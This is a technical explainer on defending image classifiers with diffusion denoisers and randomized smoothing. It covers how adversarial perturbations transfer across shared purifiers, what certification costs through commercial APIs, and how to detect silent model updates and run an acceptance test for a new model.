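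Other attacks limit how different the image looks rather than the change to each colour value. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) introduced one that makes smooth, low-frequency changes, which are hard for denoisers to remove. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.0% for both one-step diffusion denoising and a version of DiffPure, but reduced it less for *TARO*'s own purifier. Because the attack allows different changes, its 0.0% isn't directly comparable with the 42.75% above.

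### When many services share one denoiser

If a dozen services put the same public denoiser in front of different classifiers, an attacker could study the denoiser once, prepare perturbations that survive it, and try them on all twelve services. If each service used a separate denoiser, the attacker would at least have to study each one.

The risk of sharing one denoiser across classifiers depends on what the attack does to the denoised image. If it makes the denoiser produce an image that looks like another class, most classifiers would probably be fooled. If it only adds a pattern that survives denoising and fools one classifier, the others might still be right. Kassis and colleagues argue from theory that gradient attacks mainly affect the diffusion model rather than the classifier. If so, the first outcome is more likely and sharing is riskier.

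The closest large experiment is in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which used the same undefended ResNet-50 throughout and changed only the purifier in front of it. The attacker computed perturbations through a small diffusion purifier with three denoising steps, using 40 PGD iterations and averaging over five random runs. Wang and colleagues then tested the same perturbed images on eight other purifiers, with no queries or further adjustment. They used 500 ImageNet-type images and changes of up to 4/255. The table gives the percentage of images the classifier got wrong.

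| Purifier protecting the ResNet-50 | Attack on the bare classifier | Attack through the small purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Mean filter | 31.4 | 94.2 |
| Gaussian noise and filter | 32.8 | 96.2 |
| JPEG compression | 19.4 | 82.2 |
| DiffPure | 6.0 | 63.6 |
| MimicDiffusion | 24.8 | 80.8 |
| ContrastDiff | 5.0 | 58.0 |
| DCDefense | 6.0 | 69.6 |
| SSNI | 6.2 | 91.2 |
| Average | 16.5 | 79.5 |

The published average of 80.4% includes the ResNet-50 with no purifier, which the attack fooled on 87.6% of images. With changes of up to 8/255, the average rose to 98.8%. Preparing an attack took about 2.3 minutes per image.

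The attack's success depended on the purifier used to prepare it. When that purifier was a simple mean filter, the attack succeeded on only 7% to 13% of images for four of the five diffusion purifiers, and on 44% for MimicDiffusion. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that sharing a classifier isn't enough to make an attack transfer. They are right, but the high success rates in the table may still require a shared classifier.

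Tests without purifiers suggest that attacks may transfer poorly between classifiers. An attack on the undefended ResNet-50 fooled it every time, but fooled three other architectures on an average of only 2.8% of images. Between classifiers trained to resist attacks, the average was 5.8%. The best attack designed to transfer, computed on the ResNet-50, averaged only 14.3% on the other three architectures.

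The study keeps the classifier and changes the purifier, whereas a shared denoiser stays the same while the classifiers change. It therefore does not establish the danger of sharing one denoiser, and the 80.4% can't be used to estimate how many services would fail together. The low rates between bare classifiers aren't a safe estimate either, because those attacks did not have to pass through a denoiser.

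A denoiser could make attacks transfer better between classifiers. With perturbations limited to 16/255, PGD on an ordinary ResNet-50 fooled other classifiers on 6.2% of images, while PGD on a Swin transformer trained to resist attacks fooled four ordinary classifiers on 78.5%. Such training makes a network less sensitive to small irregular patterns, so an attack on it has to change features that other networks also use. An attack through a denoiser might have to do the same. At 4/255, though, an attack on a robust ResNet-50 fooled the ordinary version on only 5.6% of images, so better transfer may require large perturbations.

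A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether sharing a denoiser helps attacks transfer between classifiers. The researcher would put one denoiser in front of several classifiers, compute an attack through the denoiser and one classifier, and try the attacked images on the other classifiers. Comparing the results with those of the same attack without the denoiser would show how much sharing adds to ordinary transfer. A stronger version would attack several classifiers at once, since an attacker targeting many services wouldn't rely on one. A defender can run a small version with open classifiers before adopting a public denoiser.

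### What certificates, randomness and secrecy offer

A valid smoothing certificate holds against every attack within its radius, even if the attacker has all the weights and many other services use the same denoiser. The certificate applies only to the vote over many noisy copies. The 0.0% that *TARO* reports for one-step denoising is a reason not to use a certified pipeline's denoiser without the vote.

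The certified radii are also small compared with the perturbations in most attack tests. Changing every value of an ImageNet-sized picture by 4/255 is a perturbation of L2 length about 6, twice the largest radius Carlini and colleagues reported for ImageNet. The certificates therefore give no guarantee against attacks as large as the one that defeated the guided denoiser.

Randomness makes an attack require more computation, because the attacker has to find a perturbation that works for most random draws. In *Keep It Real* (2025), an attack on a fairly weak purifier with nine diffusion steps took two A100 processors two days. The attack started from 64 correctly classified images and left a worst-case accuracy of 14.1%. That is about 1.5 processor-hours per image, which might deter a casual attacker but not one with a valuable target. Uesato and colleagues averaged over random draws to attack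 the runner-up from 2017, which resized and padded images at random, and cut its accuracy from 36% to about 1%.

An attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly may need to succeed only once. If a perturbation fools a random purifier 20% of the time, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) warn that testing each image once underestimates this risk. *DiffBreak* found that diffusion purification collapses when the evaluation accounts for randomness and repeated submissions. Combining many runs into one answer makes chance successes rarer, but it multiplies the computation needed for every prediction.

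Denoising can also be effective in practice when attackers don't know about it, as Kurakin and colleagues accept and the 2017 result showed. But Athalye and Carlini report that defences which fail against an attacker with full knowledge also tend to fail against one without it. One reason, shown in the experiment by Wang, Zheng and colleagues, is that an attacker can use a public purifier in place of the private one. They warn that switching randomly between purifiers may also fail, because one perturbation can work against all of them.

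In that experiment, however, the attacker had the exact classifier. An API usually hides it, and the low transfer between classifiers suggests that hiding the classifier may protect more than hiding the denoiser. The attacker can still try to copy the service or search for perturbations through queries. The defender can easily keep a fine-tuned denoiser's weights private, but should assume when testing robustness that the attacker has them.

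## Certifying, running and rechecking the defence

A smoothing certificate holds only for the pipeline that the defender tested. If the classifier changes, the defender has to certify again, even if the denoiser stays the same. The provider of a commercial API may change the classifier without notice.

### One certificate per pair

Smoothing treats the denoiser and the classifier as one base classifier, so a certificate applies only to a specific combination of denoiser, classifier and σ. It also depends on everything else between the added noise and the vote, such as image resizing, the API's confidence threshold and the rule for grouping labels.

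Suppose σ is 0.25 and the old classifier gives the right label to 95% of the denoised copies of an image. With pB set to 1 − pA, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(0.95), or 0.41. If a new classifier gives that label to 80% of the same copies, the radius is 0.21.

Small updates can also reduce the certified radius. An update that changes the label on 5% of an image's noisy copies can lower pA by up to 0.05, and the same drop in pA shrinks a large radius more than a small one. A fall from 0.95 to 0.90 reduces the radius from 0.41 to 0.32, while a fall from 0.999 to 0.949 reduces it from 0.77 to 0.41.

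### From noisy copies to a radius

The certification procedure of Cohen and colleagues uses two separate batches of noisy copies:

1. Make a small first batch, denoise it and query the classifier. The most common label becomes the candidate.
2. Make n fresh copies, query again and count how many, k, get the candidate label.
3. Find the value of pA at which k or more matches out of n would occur with probability α, the accepted error rate. This value is the lower confidence bound on pA.
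4. If the bound is 0.5 or less, abstain. Otherwise, the radius is σ times Φ⁻¹ of the bound.

The second batch has to be fresh because the candidate was chosen for having the highest count in the first batch, perhaps partly by luck, so that count tends to be too high. A wrong candidate usually makes the procedure abstain and doesn't invalidate the guarantee.

The usual α of 0.001 applies to each image separately, so a defender who certifies 1,000 images will get at most one false certificate on average.

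If 95 of 100 copies match, the lower bound on pA is 0.845 and the certified radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.25. If 950 of 1,000 match, the bound rises to 0.925 and the radius to 0.36. With a true pA of 0.95, more copies would bring the radius closer to 0.41 but not beyond it. With only 100 copies per image, a user needs 95 matches to certify a radius of 0.25, although a true pA of 0.84 would be enough.

### The largest radius a sample can certify

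Even when every copy matches, the bound stays below 1. If the true probability is p, all n copies match with probability pⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives a bound of α^(1/n), so the largest possible radius is

R_max = σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

With 100 copies and α = 0.001, the bound is 0.933, Φ⁻¹(0.933) is 1.50, and the radius at σ = 0.25 is 0.375.

The next table adds the cost of certifying 500 images, with 100 further copies of each to choose the candidate label. The lower price is $10 per 10,000 images, which *HAPI* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) recorded for Microsoft's image-tagging service in both 2020 and 2022. The higher is $0.0032 per request, which Clarifai charged in the *Adapting in the Dark* experiments.

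| Copies counted per image | Largest radius at σ = 0.25 | Calls for 500 images | Cost at the lower price | Cost at the higher price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.375 | 100,000 | $100 | $320 |
| 1,000 | 0.62 | 550,000 | $550 | $1,760 |
| 10,000 | 0.80 | 5.05 million | $5,050 | $16,160 |
| 100,000 | 0.95 | 50.05 million | $50,050 | $160,160 |

Increasing the number of noisy copies from 100 to 1,000 adds about 0.24 to the largest certifiable radius. Increasing it from 10,000 to 100,000 adds only 0.15 and costs at least $45,000 more. To certify a radius of 1.0 at this noise level, the defender would need about 218,000 copies of each image, all classified the same way. Raising σ is cheaper if the denoiser can handle the extra noise.

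Salman and colleagues tested the effect on Microsoft's Azure service, with a pixel-trained denoiser and 100 ImageNet pictures. Certified accuracy was higher with 1,000 copies per picture than with 100. At σ = 0.25, some of this improvement is inevitable, because 100 copies can't certify any radius beyond 0.375. The denoiser, the service and the noise hadn't changed, so the extra copies made it possible to certify more of the robustness that was already there, although Salman and colleagues describe the result as a more robust version of the API.

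### Serving predictions

Certification measures the pipeline on a test set. In daily use, the defender usually needs only the winning label, which takes far fewer noisy copies of the input than certification does. On an RTX 2080 Ti graphics processor, Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet picture but 0.15 seconds to predict a label from 100 copies.

The prediction procedure compares the two most common labels and abstains if the lead could plausibly be due to chance. With a classifier trained on noisy images at σ = 0.25, it abstained on 12% of pictures when it used 100 noisy copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. It may abstain more often with a frozen classifier behind a denoiser, because that classifier's predictions tend to vary more across the copies.

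At 100 calls per prediction, a customer with a million images a month would pay $100,000 at the lower price, instead of $1,000 without the defence. The customer could send 100 copies of each image first, and 1,000 fresh ones only when the first vote is too close. If the abstention rates above applied, this would average 220 calls per image and leave about 4% of images without a label. The chance of returning the wrong winner would be at most 0.2%, because each of the two votes has a 0.1% error rate.

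An attacker can also try to make the defence abstain instead of giving a wrong label. Cohen and colleagues point out that a perturbation slightly smaller than the certified radius can leave the top two labels nearly tied. In the two-stage scheme, each such image would use 1,100 calls and might still get no label. The service needs a fallback, such as human review, and a limit on how many close votes one user can cause.

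Predicting a picture's label does not give it a certified radius. If a test picture has a certified radius of 0.25, its label should stay the same under any smaller perturbation, but a newly uploaded picture might be close to a decision boundary. To get a guarantee for the new picture, the customer has to certify it separately, which costs about $10 for 10,000 copies at the lower price.

### How often commercial APIs change

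In *Losing Confidence in Quality*, Cummaudo, Vasa and colleagues (2019) repeatedly sent the same pictures to the labelling services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft from April 2018 to March 2019. They found that the replies changed over time and that the companies did not communicate this clearly. Two of the three services changed the capitalisation of their labels, so a program that treats "Dog" and "dog" as different labels would report a change on every picture of a dog.

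In *Did the Model Change?* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2021), a Stanford group measured the accuracy of speech, sentiment and facial-emotion services in spring 2020 and again a year later. Accuracy moved by more than one percentage point in 12 of 36 combinations of service and dataset, sometimes downwards. The group extended the work to 63 combinations in *HAPI* and found shifts in more than 60% of them.

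The image-tagging results in *HAPI* are the most relevant to a denoiser. Between October 2020 and February 2022, Google's accuracy fell by 1% on the PASCAL dataset and rose by 3.7% on MIR. The accuracy of a smaller service, Everypixel, fell from 47% to 27% on COCO, and fewer than 30% of its replies stayed the same. A reply counted as changed if any label in its list was different, so the top label, which matters for smoothing, may have changed less often.

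A model's accuracy can stay stable even when many of its answers change. Amazon's sentiment service changed about 10% of its answers on a set of film reviews while its accuracy moved by only about one point. A defender who tracks only accuracy could therefore miss an update that invalidates the certificates for many images.

Updates seem to come in steps. When Chen and colleagues repeated the *HAPI* image-tagging tests after another six months, in August 2022, they saw little change. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) compared the results of four face-recognition services in 2022 and 2024. Three gave similar results in both years, but Amazon's Rekognition had improved. It also did better on the 2022 pictures, so a new model was the likely cause.

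The newest evidence concerns language models. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) checked 189 endpoints, each one model as offered by one provider, every hour for more than four months. They flagged 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The rate varied from 2.2 at Fireworks to zero across 19 OpenAI endpoints. Two providers replied to questions about the changes but would not give details.

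A second study, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), found lasting changes at 8 of 53 endpoints within 23 days, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. A provider's public changelog directly confirmed one of the detected changes, in which a larger model had replaced the original.

If changes occur at random, the chance of at least one in six months is 35% at the lower rate and 70% at the higher one. These rates may not apply to older image-labelling services, but they are a reasonable warning for customers sending images to vision-language models through similar endpoints. A certificate issued last year is weak evidence about how any of these services behaves today.

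### Updates, caches and rate limits during certification

The smoothing theorem allows the base classifier to be random, so it still applies if an API gives different answers to the same picture. But the count in step 2 requires the replies to be independent, each with the same probability of a match.

An update halfway through the count breaks this condition. Suppose the old model gives the candidate label to 99% of copies and the new one to 80%, and each answers half of the queries. The pooled share is 89.5%, which would give a radius of about 0.31 at σ = 0.25, but the correct radius for the new model, the only one still in service, is 0.21.

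Routing between several models is harmless if the provider picks one at random for each call and keeps the proportions fixed. It becomes a problem if the provider switches to a lighter model at busy times, a possibility that Chauvin and colleagues raise. A certificate computed at night might then not apply during the day.

A cache stores earlier replies so the provider doesn't have to run the model again. If it matches only identical files, it rarely affects certification, because every noisy copy is new. But a defender who resends saved noisy copies after a model update may get the old replies, which drawing fresh noise avoids. A cache that also matches similar images is worse, because even with fresh noise, 100 matching labels could be one reply repeated 100 times.

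A query that exceeds an API's rate limit returns an error instead of a label. Chauvin and colleagues (2026) waited and retried after such errors, which their gateway did not bill. Retrying is statistically safe as long as the errors are unrelated to what the picture shows.

Refusals and empty replies may well depend on the picture, so the defender has to count them as votes against the candidate label. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 copies get the candidate label, 500 get another label and 500 get none. Dropping the last group raises the candidate's share from 90% to 94.7% and, before allowing for sampling error, raises the radius from 0.32 to about 0.40, an increase that isn't justified.

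Rate limits also make an update during the test more likely, because they make the test longer. At ten calls per second, certifying 500 images with 10,000 copies each takes nearly six days. Finishing each image before starting the next means that an update can spoil the count for only one image.

### Watching for a change

Certifying every day would be too expensive, but a defender can watch for changes to the model with a small fixed set of pictures. A 2026 method by Chauvin and colleagues detects changes in language models using prompts for which the model's two most likely first words are almost tied. Even a slight change to the model tends to break the tie. Hourly checks cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year.

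The same idea should work for images, although these studies did not try it. The defender would choose 100 denoised pictures whose top two labels have nearly equal scores, send them to the API every day and record the top label for each. This would take 36,500 calls a year and cost $37 at the lower price or $117 at the higher one.

The first step is to send the set several times on one day to see how much the replies vary without any update. This variation can be large. *You Cannot Photograph the Same Street Twice* (Tan, 2026) used a vision-language model to score repeated photographs of unchanged streets and found that about half of the variation in the scores came from the scoring itself.

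Repeated testing also produces false alarms. A daily test at the 5% level would raise about 18 a year even if the API never changed. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead accumulates evidence with e-values, statistics whose average is at most 1 when nothing has changed. If the e-values are constructed correctly, their running product has at most a 1% chance of ever exceeding 100 without a real change. The defender can therefore check it every day and stop at any time.

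An alarm doesn't show whether robustness has fallen. The defender can remeasure accuracy with fewer queries by using MASA, the sampling method from *Did the Model Change?*. MASA groups test items by correct label and difficulty, then sends more queries from the groups where the API's answers vary most. In some tests, it needed 90% fewer queries than random sampling to estimate the shift equally well. It estimates only changes in accuracy and in the pattern of mistakes, so new certificates still require a new count for each image.

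### An acceptance test for a new model

When the target changes, the defender can test the candidate pipelines on the same images, with σ, the radius, the number of copies and the decision rule fixed beforehand. The test has five parts:

- **The new model alone**, on clean images without added noise. If its accuracy is already too low, no denoiser will fix that.
- **Smoothing with no denoiser.** This gives the undefended baseline. A new model that handles noise well may not need a denoiser.
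- **A general denoiser**, such as a public diffusion model or one trained with the pixel loss.
- **The reused denoiser** from the previous model.
- **A matched denoiser**, if the defender has the new model's weights and can afford the training.

The defender should alternate between the pipelines image by image, so that an update during the test affects them all about equally. Tan similarly kept each comparison within one batch of queries because API models can change. The defender can also send the fixed monitoring set before and after the test. If the replies have changed, the defender should discard the results and start again.

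Suppose a company has 500 test images and the weights of a new classifier, which labels 88% of the clean images correctly. The company uses σ = 0.25 and 1,000 noisy copies per image. As a trial, it also trains a matched denoiser at this noise level only. It decides beforehand to keep the reused denoiser unless another denoiser certifies at least five percentage points more images at radius 0.25. The results below are invented.

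| Pipeline | Accuracy on unattacked images | Images certified at radius 0.25 | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No denoiser | 20% | 50 | 10% |
| General denoiser | 71% | 245 | 49% |
| Reused denoiser | 74% | 255 | 51% |
| Matched denoiser | 77% | 300 | 60% |

The share of gain kept is (51 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 0.82. If both denoisers also certify the 50 images that need no denoiser, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.75 to 0.89.

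To compare two denoisers, the company looks at the images on which they differ. Suppose the matched denoiser certifies 75 images that the reused one doesn't, and the reused one certifies 30 that the matched one doesn't. With b = 75, c = 30 and N = 500, the lead is (b − c)/N, or 9 points, and its standard error is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N = √(105 − 4.05) / 500 ≈ 0.020

The 95% interval is 9 ± 3.9 points, or 5.1 to 12.9. All of it is above the five-point limit, so the company should switch to the matched denoiser and fine-tune at its other noise levels too. If the interval had been 2 to 10, the company would have needed more images, and four times as many would halve the interval's width.

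If the matched denoiser instead led by 1 point, with an interval of −2 to 4, the company could keep the reused denoiser and skip the remaining training. If the general denoiser led the reused one by 9 points and the matched one did no better, the company should replace the reused denoiser with the general one. In the table, the general denoiser is two points behind, so the company has no reason to switch to it.

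An API customer without a matched denoiser can't calculate the share of gain kept, but can compare the general and reused denoisers with a third one fine-tuned on a surrogate for the new model. Testing all three on 500 images, with 1,000 copies per image, takes 1.65 million calls, which cost $1,650 at the lower price and $5,280 at the higher one. The customer can save a third of that by testing the general and reused denoisers first, and fine-tuning the third only if neither reaches the certified accuracy that the application needs.
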